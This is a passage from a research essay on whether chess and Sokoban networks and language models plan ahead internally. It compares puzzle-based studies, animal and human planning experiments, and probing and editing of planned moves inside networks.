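Sacrifices may need more look-ahead than other tactics. But Little Demon 2 may simply have learned that losing a piece is bad. If so, the filter selects exceptions to that rule, and Leela could handle many of them with patterns specific to sacrifices, such as a knight check that pulls a pawn away from the king. The effects that Jenner and colleagues measured inside Leela were generally weaker on the other 17% of puzzles (about 3,800), and they themselves suggest that some of the components they identified may specialise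 in sacrifices.

Keeping only the puzzles that Leela solves makes sense for the study's purpose, since we wouldn't expect a network that misses the winning line to represent it. But it limits the claim to how Leela sometimes succeeds. The set can't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions, or which heuristic determines its move when it fails. It also leaves out puzzles that Leela solves in its intermediate layers but gets wrong in its final output, which Sandmann and colleagues later found to be common.

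Requiring one winning move and one obvious reply also removes useful positions with two competing plans. Jenner told Filan about an informal trial on a few positions where two first moves led to checkmate. Blocking one of the moves inside the network left its estimate of winning high, while blocking both made the estimate fall. This result looks more like a comparison of plans than anything in the main puzzle set, but Jenner's group never found a way to run the trial on many puzzles.

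### The case against learned search

A reader of Jenner's account argued that all of this evidence fits *multi-move pattern recognition*, in which Leela learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a bishop or queen guards g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. Leela then learns exceptions one at a time, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4, so the sacrifice fails.

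Such a network also has to store information about h4, so researchers would find that square important whether or not the network looks ahead. The two kinds of network would differ in unfamiliar positions. If no training game contained a bishop that could retreat to h6, a network relying on the pattern would still choose the sacrifice, while one that looked ahead would detect the block.

Jenner answered that there is no sharp boundary between the two. A network might learn the exception for one bishop on one square, for every rook check on the h-file, for rook checks anywhere, or for any long-range attack that a piece can block. He placed Leela in the middle of this range. He accepted that it probably doesn't run a fully general algorithm, but thought it uses some of the same mechanisms for future moves across many kinds of position.

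The critic then tested Leela on composed chess problems, which people design to be surprising and which look unlike positions from real games. A conventional engine could confirm 54,424 of 193,704 problems, and the critic kept the 1,895 of those that had only one winning move. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten of White's moves.

Leela's network has one output that chooses a move and another that estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing, and the two share most of their layers. If Leela finds the first move because it has found the mate, the estimated chance of winning should be close to 100%. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems, but its estimated chance of winning averaged only about 40% on the mates it solved, against 30% on those it missed. The estimate did not depend on the length of the mate, and even on solved problems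 it dropped to almost zero when White had far less material. Leela also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, whereas the critic expected a player who calculates to do the opposite.

Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often found the first move by luck, because it looked natural. His group had excluded such cases by discarding puzzles that the weak network could solve. The critic had considered a similar filter but expected people to object that it selected positions networks are bad at. They disagreed less than their opposing titles suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and the critic accepted that Leela might combine patterns with occasional look-ahead.

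The low estimates are good evidence that Leela doesn't recognise most of these mates as wins. They are weaker evidence about ordinary chess, because the test had no control. Running the same check on short mates from real games would show whether the estimate ever rises sharply when Leela finds one. The trend with length is harder to interpret because, as the critic noted, the composer of a short problem has few moves and may put the surprise into the first one. Length and surprise may therefore vary together.

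### Accuracy by the depth of look-ahead required

Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, measured this more directly. They took image and video generators and trained them on up to three million Lichess puzzles to mark the best move on a picture of the board. The models receive no rules and have no search program. For each of 10,000 new puzzles, the researchers found the shallowest search depth at which the engine Stockfish chose the right move. They compared the models with an explicit heuristic that plays a checkmate if there is one, otherwise the best capture, otherwise a check. These are the percentages of correct first moves:

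| Stockfish depth needed | Puzzles | Video model | Mate, capture or check | Copying similar training positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,748 | 69.2 | 42.3 | 29.2 |
| 2–3 | 1,246 | 47.5 | 23.4 | 19.4 |
| 4–5 | 537 | 44.1 | 23.6 | 20.3 |
| 6–9 | 317 | 41.0 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| 10–30 | 145 | 44.8 | 24.1 | 15.9 |

The video model beats the heuristic by 20 to 27 points at every depth, so it has learned much more than "capture or check". But its accuracy hardly falls beyond depth 1. If the model looked ahead a fixed number of moves, its lead should shrink once puzzles exceed that number. A large store of patterns would explain the steady accuracy more easily, because a pattern can be just as recognisable whether the gain comes in three moves or fifteen.

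However, Stockfish's depth is an imperfect measure of how much look-ahead a puzzle needs. Even a depth-1 search plays out any exchange of pieces before it evaluates the position, and its evaluation network was trained on deeper searches. Some "depth 1" puzzles would therefore need several moves of look-ahead from a simpler player. The deep puzzles are also harder for people, with an average rating of 2232, compared with 1649 for the shallow ones. Among puzzles of similar rating, the video model was only 2.4 points worse on those that needed depth 6 or more.

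The same model does get worse on longer checkmates. It found the first move in 92.4% of mates in one, 87.2% of mates in two, 76.7% of mates in three and 64.4% of longer ones. Leela showed the opposite trend on composed problems. Both the networks and the puzzles differ, and a trend with depth means little unless researchers hold constant how surprising the first move is.

Very shallow puzzles can be informative too. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a position where a newer and stronger Leela network can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gives that move a probability of 28.8% and a different pawn capture 35.8%. A network that reliably checked the result of every legal move would prefer the checkmate, so the example rules out such a check, even one move deep. It doesn't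 rule out look-ahead along a few promising lines.

In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), further training by unrestricted self-play improved a search-free chess network on short mates but cut its result on mates at depth five to 7% of the original network's. The usual method of encouraging varied play made the network worse at every depth. Only one version, which kept the network's exploration close to its original move preferences, beat the original at all depths. If a single look-ahead procedure produced both short and long mates, we would expect the network's results on them to improve or decline together more often. Still, self-play might have made the network too confident in safer moves without damaging the procedure.

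### What a good diagnostic set needs

The puzzle set should be based on an explicit heuristic, as in the comparison by Stockfish depth but not in the weak-network filter. A rule such as "capture, otherwise check" gives a definite prediction for each position. Little Demon 2, the weak network, follows a mixture of rules that nobody has identified, so outperforming it doesn't show which of those rules the stronger network has gone beyond.

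Such a test also needs matched controls, where the obvious move is right. Razlighi and colleagues built 500 maps on which a band of mud or sand lies between an agent and its goal. Entering a floor square adds 1 to a route's total, mud adds 2 and sand adds 4. The route with the lowest total crosses the band on half of the maps and goes round it on the other half, so a heuristic that always takes the fewest steps scores exactly 50%. Their image model was right on 88.0% of the crossing maps and 82.0% of the detour maps. The video model scored 92.8% and 60.8%, a strong bias towards crossing that its average of 76.8% would hide.

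A similar test in chess changed positions by removing or moving a single piece. Stockfish then sorted the new positions into those where the original move was still clearly best and those where another move was. The image model kept its original move in 82.3% of the first group and 35.3% of the second. Copying the move from the most similar training position kept the original move in 36.2% and 32.1%. The model is therefore not just recalling similar boards, though this test can't rule out that it relies on learned patterns detailed enough to include the changed piece.

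Filan asked Jenner how large an effect would have to be to vindicate the look-ahead explanation. Jenner said that the effects were large where they appeared, but that some puzzles showed none even after the filtering. He added that his group could explain away many of those cases, but that perhaps readers shouldn't find that convincing. Researchers should state before they see the results which puzzles they expect to show the effect and how many exceptions would count against the explanation.

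Another experiment by Razlighi and colleagues shows how precise such a prediction can be. Each map has two mirror-image corridors, and a wall blocks one of them *k* squares from the entrance. Every map has a twin with the wall in the other corridor, so a model that ignores the wall must score 50%. A model trained only on the first move scored 99.4% with the wall one square away, 92.8% at two squares and 57.8% at three, and was at chance from five squares on. A model also trained to draw the next eight moves stayed above 99% up to eight squares and scored 91.6% at twelve.

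The first model's apparent limit on how far it can look ahead disappeared after eight times as much training, when it solved every test map. The prediction therefore has to specify the amount of training as well as the distance. Even perfect scores would not establish search here, because the heuristic "enter the corridor that has no wall across it" works at any distance.

Controlling the training data would test the pattern explanation more directly. Leela's critic proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate, with one tactic left out of the mate examples but kept in the move examples. A network that looks ahead could still play out its own moves and recognise the mate at the end, whereas one that relies on patterns would have no mate examples of that tactic to draw on. Jenner expected even a network without look-ahead to pass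 if the missing tactic was narrow, because the two outputs could share most of their computation. He was much less sure about a broad tactic, such as every mate on the back row. Researchers would therefore need to test both narrow and broad tactics, and state beforehand how broad the missing tactic must be before they expect a network without look-ahead to fail.

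## Tests of planning from animal and human psychology

The chess and Sokoban puzzles each use positions where a particular heuristic goes wrong. Psychologists have tested animals this way for about a century, because they also had to infer from behaviour whether a subject looks ahead. The usual alternative to planning is habit, in which an animal repeats whatever earned a reward in the same situation before, without any expectation of what will follow. Each of the main tests rules out a simple explanation of this kind, but a slightly better one often still fits the results.

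### Making the reward worthless

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. They then made some of the rats ill after feeding them pellets away from the lever. When they returned the rats to the lever, those that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less. Pressing no longer delivered pellets, so the rats could not learn at this stage that it led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are bad.

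A pure habit fails this test because "press when you see the lever" doesn't depend on the pellets' current value. Adams showed in 1982 that more training can turn goal-directed behaviour into habit. Rats that had pressed 100 times pressed less after the pellets became worthless, while rats that had pressed 500 times did not.

Devaluation tests separate goal-directed action from habit, but they don't show that an animal searches. A rat can pass by storing one link from the lever to the pellets and checking the pellets' current value, without comparing alternatives.

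The test is much less informative when researchers apply it to a network whose input includes the goal. A maze network's input image shows the end square, and a Sokoban agent's input shows the targets. Researchers can move either, but the network was trained on thousands of different goals, so any competent heuristic will respond to the change. The rats' task was difficult because they learned the relevant facts at different times. A DRC (the recurrent Sokoban agent) doesn't receive reward as an input, so researchers can't lower the value of finishing a level without retraining the network, which could also change its habits.

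### Preparing for a need that is not yet felt

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is that only humans can act against their current desires to satisfy future ones. An animal that stores food while hungry may only be responding to its hunger, so researchers test the hypothesis using *specific satiety*, the loss of appetite for a food the animal has just eaten a lot of. If the animal still stores that food for a time when it will want it again, it has acted against its current desire. According to the review *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024), scrub-jays, Eurasian jays and squirrel monkeys have passed tests of this general kind, while rats and rhesus macaques appear to fail.

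The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a related test, based on a story about a girl who dreams of a party where she can't eat the pudding because she didn't bring a spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. To pass the "spoon test", an animal must pick up a tool in one place for a problem it expects to face later in another place.

Raby, Alexis and colleagues (2007), in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, applied the idea to birds that naturally hide food. On six consecutive days, each jay spent the first two hours of the morning in one of two compartments, one that always provided breakfast or one that never did. On the sixth evening, for the only time in the experiment, the jays could hide food in both compartments, and they hid more in the one without breakfast. In a second experiment, each compartment provided a different food, and in each one the jays hid more of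 the food it had not provided.

Delayed learning can't explain these results, because the jays had only one chance to hide food and hadn't recovered any beforehand. Critics had used it to explain earlier caching experiments, arguing that a jay that digs up a useful store might remember hiding it and become more likely to hide food there again.

The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested another explanation, which became known as compensatory caching. Jays may tend to hide a food where they have not found it before. This spreads their supplies evenly and protects them from thieves, and it doesn't require a jay to think about tomorrow.

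Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, designed an experiment to separate the two. Their jays visited three compartments in rotation for nine days, while the food conditions alternated daily. If a jay started in compartment A without food, its experience would be:

| Compartment | Three visits, in order | Visits without food | Next visit if the pattern continued |
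|---|---|---|---|
| A | No food, food, no food | 2 | Food |
| B | Food, no food, food | 1 | No food |
| C | No food, food, no food | 2 | Food |

A jay that compensates for past shortages should hide more food in compartments A and C, while one that predicts the next visit should hide more in B. In two experiments, with nine birds and then eight, the jays were best described as spreading their food evenly over all three compartments.

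This lowers confidence in both explanations, though the test was much harder for a planner than the original. The full pattern takes six days to repeat, so the jays saw it only one and a half times before they had to predict from it. They were also Eurasian jays, not scrub-jays. However, *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) reports that the original result also failed to replicate in Canada jays. The claim that scrub-jays planned breakfast now rests on a small body of evidence, which Shettleworth's explanation may still account for.

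### The ravens and the learning model

Critics of the jay studies also argued that hiding food could be a specialised instinct. *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) therefore tested ravens on tasks they don't perform in the wild. The ravens learned to open a box with a stone and to exchange a bottle cap for food with a person. Later, with no box or trading partner present, each bird chose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. It got the chance to use the object 15 minutes after choosing.

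The ravens picked and used the stone in 78.6% of trials, and they chose the cap 143 times out of 144. In later tests they succeeded after a delay of 17 hours. They also passed up a smaller piece of food for the stone or cap in about 73% of trials, but always took the food when neither was available. Kabadayi and Osvath emphasised the first trials, when the birds had not yet experienced the delay. In all eight of these, across five birds and two tasks, the raven chose the useful object. Picking at random from four objects would produce that result about once in 65,000 attempts.

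Looking only at first trials rules out learning during the test, but not a preference formed earlier. The ravens had practised with the stone and had traded the cap for food 35 times. In Scientific American's *Nevermore, or Tomorrow?*, Alex Taylor and Jonathan Redshaw objected that the birds might simply have linked the object with excellent food. They proposed adding a second tool that the birds associated equally with good food but could not use in the coming task, or destroying the box in front of the bird to see whether it still wanted the stone.

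Kabadayi and Osvath partly answered the objection that the object had a fixed appeal to the ravens. The ravens preferred the object to the smaller food in 100% of trials when they could use it immediately, compared with about 73% when they had to wait. The researchers argued that the delay should not matter if the appeal were fixed.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested the objection by simulating a learner that cannot imagine future events. The model stores two numbers. The first, $v_{S \to B}$, is the value of doing $B$ in situation $S$. The second, $w_S$, is the value the situation itself has acquired. When an action leads from $S$ to a new situation $S'$, whose inborn value is $u_{S'}$, both values change:

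$$\Delta v_{S \to B} = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - v_{S \to B}), \qquad \Delta w_S = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - w_S)$$

This example uses Lind's parameters, $\alpha = 0.2$, a food value of 6 and a starting $v$ of 1, but leaves out the small cost he assigned to each action. In each trial, a raven takes a stone, which brings it to the box, and then uses the stone to get food. After eight trials, the box has a value of about 5.0 and taking the stone has a value of about 3.1, because value has spread backwards from the food to the box and then to taking the stone. Without $w$, the value of taking the stone falls from 1 to about 0.17, because no food follows that action directly.

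With both kinds of memory, the simulated animals reproduced most of the pattern. Ravens scored higher than apes, and choices were nearly perfect without a delay but less accurate with one. Lind attributes the effect of the delay to how often and how directly a correct choice led to food. Without $w$, the model failed. The full model still underestimated the ravens' success with the stone, fitted one of the ape experiments poorly, and didn't cover birds that hide food. Lind appropriately concludes only that associative learning can't be ruled out.

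Some proponents of animal planning had made the same concession. *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) reported that chimpanzees and orangutans can trade after a considerable delay, but acknowledged that the apes may have chosen the object because training had heavily reinforced it.

The two sides also disagreed about the word "planning". In *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) defined flexible planning as deciding about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in areas where it has no inborn predisposition. Lind pointed out that his model meets this definition even though it can't simulate any outcome. A learner can meet this definition without search, as it can with Guez and colleagues' behavioural definition of planning.

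### A test designed by both sides

Researchers from both sides of the dispute, including Taylor, then ran a preregistered experiment together. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) gave crows three tools that had all earned food before: a stick for a tube, a stone for a platform and a hook for a dispenser. Each crow saw one baited apparatus for a minute. Five minutes later, in another compartment, it chose among the three tools, a ball and a piece of apple. Ten minutes after that, it regained access to the apparatus.

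The crows learned this sequence with the tube, which made the stick the object most often paired with food. The test trials alternated between the platform and the dispenser, so a crow that relied on that pairing would choose the stick and fail. One crow chose correctly in 9 of 10 trials, two in 7 and one in 3. Guessing would give 2 correct choices on average.

This rules out the explanation that worked for the ravens, that one object has the highest value whatever comes next. But the crows had practised all three pairings, so they could still have followed the rule "take the tool that goes with the last apparatus you saw". That requires a good memory, but not evaluating several futures. Boeckle and colleagues accept that they can't completely exclude associative learning. They suggest visibly removing or destroying the apparatus before the choice, in which case a crow that understood the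 consequence would take the apple.

The future-need tests are hard to apply to networks because an agent that plays Sokoban has no appetite that rises and falls. A designer could simulate hunger, but the agent would go through thousands of cycles of hunger and satiety in training, which would reward a habit of storing food. The useful part of the crow experiment is its structure, in which several plans have all succeeded before and the subject must remember a cue that is no longer visible to know which one will succeed next. Researchers could build this test for any network with memory.

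### Detours and hesitation

An animal can follow a familiar route by habit, but it can't rely on habit to decide what to do when the route is blocked. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik trained rats in a maze with three paths to food. The rats preferred the shortest path, then the middle one, then the longest. The two shorter paths shared their last section. When the experimenters blocked that section, most rats that ran into the block went back and took the longest path, skipping the middle one.

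This design is useful because it separates two responses to an obstacle. A rat that simply switches to its next favourite path takes the middle one and meets the same block. To avoid the block, the rat has to use the fact that the two paths join. Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success, partly because details of the maze mattered a lot.

An easier detour provides much weaker evidence of planning. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) describes chicks that, with no previous experience, move away from an object they want in order to get round a barrier, and presents this as evidence of abilities beyond learned association. That may be right, but the chicks could also be following an inherited rule for barriers.

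Bush and colleagues ran detour tests of this kind when they changed the walls in Sokoban levels, and the agent usually switched to the new route. Since the agent can see the whole board, a good set of rules could also produce the new route. The three-path design would be a harder test, particularly if the block appears after the agent has set out and the agent's second-favourite route shares the blocked section. A network without memory, such as the chess network Leela, has no earlier plan to revise, so it processes a changed position like any other new position.

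Rats also pause at junctions and look one way and then the other, which Tolman interpreted as weighing the options. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from the hippocampus, a brain region with cells that normally respond to the animal's current location. While the rats paused at a decision point, the cells' activity represented locations ahead of them, first along one arm of the maze and then along the other. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) cite such research as a sign that animals look ahead, and note that hippocampal activity has been linked to planning both at the moment of choice and in the background.

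The pause alone is weaker evidence of planning than the recordings. An animal that gathers noisy evidence about which option is better, and acts once the evidence passes a threshold, will take longer when two options have similar values, even if it never predicts the result of either. Human thinking time is also ambiguous. In online chess, people's thinking time depends partly on how much further calculation would improve their move, as it would for an efficient searcher, but a player could also learn to recognise such positions by their appearance.

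Recurrent agents that can choose when to act can also show hesitation, as the Sokoban agent does when it paces. The neural half of the test is even better suited to networks, because researchers can record every activation. They would look for signs of one route and then another before the agent commits to either. Researchers have mostly measured whether a plan gradually becomes more accurate, but that could also happen in a network that considers only one route.

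### The two-step task

The most widely used test of planning in people replaces mazes with a small gamble. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues asked people to make a first choice between two options, here called Left and Right. Left leads to the Red room 70% of the time and to the Blue room 30% of the time. Right has the opposite odds. Each room then offers a chance of a reward, and the chances drift slowly, so participants have to keep learning. (In the original, the participant also makes a choice inside the room, which I leave out here to keep the arithmetic short.)

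Suppose a participant chooses Left, unexpectedly lands in Blue, and wins. A habit learner credits the win to Left. If every value starts at 0.5 and each result moves the chosen option's value a fifth of the way towards 1 after a win or 0 after a loss, Left rises to 0.6 while Right stays at 0.5, so the habit learner chooses Left again.

A planner instead credits the win to the Blue room, whose value rises to 0.6 while Red stays at 0.5. It then works out what each first choice is worth from the odds:

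$$\text{Left} = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.53, \qquad \text{Right} = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.57$$

The planner switches to Right, because that is the more reliable way back to Blue. The two learners also disagree after a loss in the unlikely room:

| Room reached | Result | Habit learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely room | Win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unlikely room | Win | Repeat | Switch |
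| Likely room | Loss | Switch | Switch |
| Unlikely room | Loss | Switch | Repeat |

Daw and colleagues found that people's choices reflected a mixture of habit and planning. People were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, as a habit learner would, but the effect also depended on whether the choice had led to the likely room, as it would for a planner.

In 2015 Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed that simpler strategies can produce the planner's pattern. One of them is a list of four rules:

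- After a win in Red, choose Left.
- After a loss in Red, choose Right.
- After a win in Blue, choose Right.
- After a loss in Blue, choose Left.

These rules give the planner's answer in every row of the table. A player can follow them without knowing the odds, remembering the first choice or predicting anything, and could learn them as ordinary habits cued by the last room and result. A player could also keep track of which room is currently better and have one fixed habit for each case. This works especially well when one room is good, the other is bad, and they occasionally swap.

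Akam and colleagues also identified a statistical problem. A habit learner that already prefers the better option tends to reach the better room by the likely route and win there. It then repeats its choice because of its existing preference, but an analysis of only the last trial can make this pattern look like planning. Accounting for whether the first choice was the better one reduces this error.

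Simple strategies are a greater danger with long training because the subject has more time to learn them. People usually do a few hundred trials after the experimenter has explained the odds, whereas rodents may need many thousands in adapted versions of the task. Networks train on even more.

The two-step task also can't test deep planning. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that simple planning tasks limit how deeply anyone can plan, so a perfect score would show at most that the subject can look one uncertain step ahead.

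### Changing the rewards or changing the route

Between habit and full planning lies a strategy called the *successor representation*. The learner stores, for each state, how often it expects to visit every other state afterwards. If $M(s, s')$ is the expected number of visits to $s'$ after starting in $s$, and $R(s')$ is the reward there, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s, s')\,R(s')$$

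The learner knows where it will end up, but it has forgotten the individual steps that lead there.

In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues built an experiment around this difference. Imagine two chains of rooms, $1 \to 3 \to 5$ and $2 \to 4 \to 6$, with $10 in room 5 and $1 in room 6. After learning both chains, a participant prefers to start in room 1. The participant then starts several times from rooms 3 and 4 only, and discovers one of two changes:

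| What changes | Habit learner | Successor representation | Full planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rewards in rooms 5 and 6 swap | Still prefers 1 | Prefers 2 | Prefers 2 |
| Room 3 now leads to 6, and room 4 to 5 | Still prefers 1 | Still prefers 1 | Prefers 2 |

When the rewards swap, the successor representation still correctly predicts that room 1 leads to room 5. Multiplying these predictions by the new rewards gives $1 for room 1 and $10 for room 2, so the learner switches to room 2 without working through the steps. When the links swap, the learner corrects its predictions for rooms 3 and 4 but doesn't revisit room 1, so it still expects room 1 to lead to room 5. A full planner puts the steps together again ($1 \to 3 \to 6$) and gets the right answer.

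Making the pellets worthless changes the reward, so a rat with a successor representation would pass the devaluation test. Only a change in the transitions distinguishes using stored predictions from planning step by step. Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted to both kinds of change, but more successfully when the rewards changed. This suggests that people combine stored predictions with some step-by-step computation.

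A learner could also pass the transition test by rehearsing. If it replays old experiences during a break between the change and the choice, it can update its prediction for room 1 in advance and then choose without looking ahead. Researchers can check for this by varying the length of the break, since a learner that relies on rehearsal should do worse without one.

Adding a wall to a Sokoban board also changes the transitions, but the wall experiments differ from the human experiment because the network sees the new wall at every tick and can recompute its predictions from the picture. The human participant learns about the change in one place and has to apply it in another. An equivalent test for a recurrent agent would show each part of the board only when the agent is near it. The agent would learn the layout, find a blocked link far from the start, and then return to the start to choose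 a route.

### Giving the tests to networks

The two-step task was among the first of these tests given to a neural network. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on many episodes of a simplified version of the task. The network received its last action and reward as inputs. They then froze its weights, so anything it learned within an episode had to be held in its activations. The frozen network switched after a win in the unlikely room, as a planner does. Wang and colleagues argued that model-free training had produced a second learning procedure inside the network that behaves like a model-based one.

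The result shows that the way researchers train a network does not determine how it will behave afterwards, but it is weak evidence of search. The network had a great deal of practice on a task whose structure stayed the same, and in the simplified version the better room swapped from time to time. The strategies identified by Akam and colleagues work best under these conditions. A strategy that remembers the last room and result and applies four rules reproduces the main finding, and keeping a running estimate of which room is better would account for influences from earlier trials.

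Researchers could change the odds so that Left usually leads to Blue. The four rules would then give the wrong choice every time, while a planner that tracks the odds would recover after a few trials. A network trained only on fixed odds might fail this test because it never had a reason to track them, so researchers would need to vary the odds in training. But the network could then learn a better heuristic, with four rules for each arrangement and a signal for which four to use. Researchers can limit this problem by holding back particular combinations, for example by training on graphs with many different layouts and testing on layouts the network has not seen.

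Language models can take such tests without special training, because a prompt can describe the rooms, links and rewards. In 2023 Momennejad and colleagues introduced CogEval, a procedure for testing language models on tasks adapted from human experiments. They presented graphs to eight models, including GPT-4, as buildings, social networks or collections of objects, and asked the models to find routes, adapt to changed rewards or links, and use shortcuts and detours. The models did well on some simple problems, but they also invented links, took unnecessarily long routes and got stuck in loops. The researchers concluded that the models showed no evidence of a general ability to plan.

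Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the types of error are still informative. A model that uses a non-existent link may have misread or forgotten the description, which is a different problem from failing to compare routes. Asking it to list the links first would help to separate the two. A model that writes out its reasoning may succeed by listing routes and rejecting them in the text. The system as a whole would then be searching, but this would not show that the network searches within a single forward pass.

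The tests therefore place quite different demands on a network:

| Test | What the network needs | DRC | Leela's policy network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devaluation | Reward or goal as an input | Only by changing targets | No | Yes, in the prompt |
| Future need | Needs that change over time | No | No | Only as a described situation |
| Detour | An earlier plan to revise | Yes | No | Yes, over several turns |
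| Hesitation | Control over when to act | Yes, by pacing | No | Yes, if it can reason at variable length |
| Two-step task | Memory across trials, and past rewards as inputs | No | No | Yes, in the prompt |
| Changed transitions | A way to learn new links without new weights | Only as visible walls | No | Yes, in the prompt |

Detour and changed-transition tests transfer best to neural networks because they depend on the structure of the problem, not on the subject's body or appetites. They are most informative when the network has to remember the change and apply it elsewhere. Devaluation tests and the two-step task transfer to networks that learn within an episode, but passing them is weaker evidence of planning in a network that has practiced for millions of trials than in a person who has just read the instructions.

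## Reading and changing planned moves inside the network

Researchers can use a probe to read a neural network's future moves from its internal activity, and can then change them. Several groups have done both with the Sokoban agent and the chess network. A network may hold information that it doesn't use, so reading a future move doesn't show that the network uses that information. Changing the move and observing what the network does can test this.

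### Reading future moves

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about each square of the Sokoban board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible labels for each are up, down, left, right and never. The labels depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers had to run each episode to its end before labeling its positions. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

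Each layer of the DRC (the recurrent Sokoban agent) stores 32 numbers per square in its memory. A probe for a single square has one weight for each combination of number and answer, so with five possible answers it has only 160 weights. The agent does not use most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, which is the average of the separate F1 scores for the five answers. If 95 squares in 100 have the label "never", such a probe is 95% accurate, but its macro F1 is just under 0.2.

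In all three layers, probes on the agent's activations scored far higher than probes on the raw board. Bush and colleagues also tried probes that read a 3 × 3 patch of squares instead of a single square. The larger patch helped the raw-board probes a lot but made little difference to the activation probes, which suggests that the network stores each planned move at the square where the move will happen.

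Taufeeque and colleagues built a similar probe that reads all three layers at once. On hard levels it scored an F1 of 86.4% for box pushes and 72.3% for the agent's own steps. It predicted the correct direction of a box's move 50 steps ahead more than 90% of the time, although the median solution in the training levels takes only 30 steps. The 90% figure covers only moves that happened, so marking too many squares would not lower it, but would lower the F1 score.

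In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues found they could read the plan without a probe. The three layers have 96 channels in total, each a grid of numbers with one entry per square. The researchers inspected all 96 and found 20 that mark future box pushes and 10 that mark the agent's future steps, each for a particular direction. Some of these channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later ones. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-range channel stores the second push until the first is over, and the second push then moves to a short-range channel.

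For the chess network Leela, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the third move of a puzzle, which is the solver's second. They used puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line, so the probe had a correct answer to find. Let $h_y$ be the activations at square $y$ and $t_1$ the square where the first move lands. The probability that the third move lands on $y$ is

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

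where $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The probe gives every square a score for how well its activations match those at the first landing square, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. It found the right square 92% of the time when it read the activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe did not work out the answer by itself.

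### Why a readable plan is weak evidence

In a game without chance, an agent's present situation fixes its whole future if the agent always takes its most probable move. Write $s_t$ for the situation at time $t$ (including the agent's memory), $\pi$ for the agent's way of choosing a move and $T$ for the rules that determine what happens next. Then

$$a_{t+1} = \pi(s_{t+1}) = \pi\big(T(s_t, \pi(s_t))\big)$$

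and so on for every later move. This holds whether $\pi$ searches or follows a single crude rule. In the tiny level at the start of this topic, an agent that always pushes the nearest box will push the near one down every time, and a probe could easily learn to read "down" at that square. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of language models, gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but the task requires no planning.

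The comparison with the raw board removes part of this problem. A probe with 160 weights can't play the game forward, so if it can read a route from the activations but not from the board, the network must have done some of the computation. That computation might still be a heuristic. For example, an agent might push each box towards its nearest target by computing, for every square, the direction a box there should move. A probe could recover the whole route by following these directions from the box to the target, even though the agent only ever uses the direction for the box's current square.

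Two details count against the heuristic of a table with one direction per square. The probes must also label squares that no box will cross as "never", and a probe that reads one square at a time would struggle to pick these out if every square had a direction. Such a table also couldn't hold two different pushes from the same square, as the long-range and short-range channels do. The decoding evidence therefore favours a stored route. It doesn't show how the network arrived at that route, which it could have laid down by rule without considering another.

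A similar objection applies to the chess probe, because a network that had learned the knight sacrifice on g6 only as a pattern would also store information about h4. The copy with random weights is a weak comparison because it has learned nothing about chess. A much better comparison would be a network that had learned the pattern but could not look ahead, and nobody has built one.

### Rewriting the plan

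If the network uses the moves that a probe reads, changing them should change its behaviour. Bush and colleagues did this with the probe's own weights. Let $g_{x,y}$ be the 32 numbers in the network's memory at square $(x, y)$, and $w_k$ the probe's weights for answer $k$, such as "left". The edit is

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

which raises the probe's score for "left" at that square. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In half of the levels the routes are for the agent to walk, and in the other half they are for a box. The researchers wrote "never" onto squares of the short route at every step, and wrote a direction onto one square to start the agent or box along the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. They used 200 levels of each kind, which they made from 25 designs by rotating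 and reflecting them.

As a control, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size. The percentages of successful edits were:

| Route edited | Layer | Probe's vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 |
| Agent's path | 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 |
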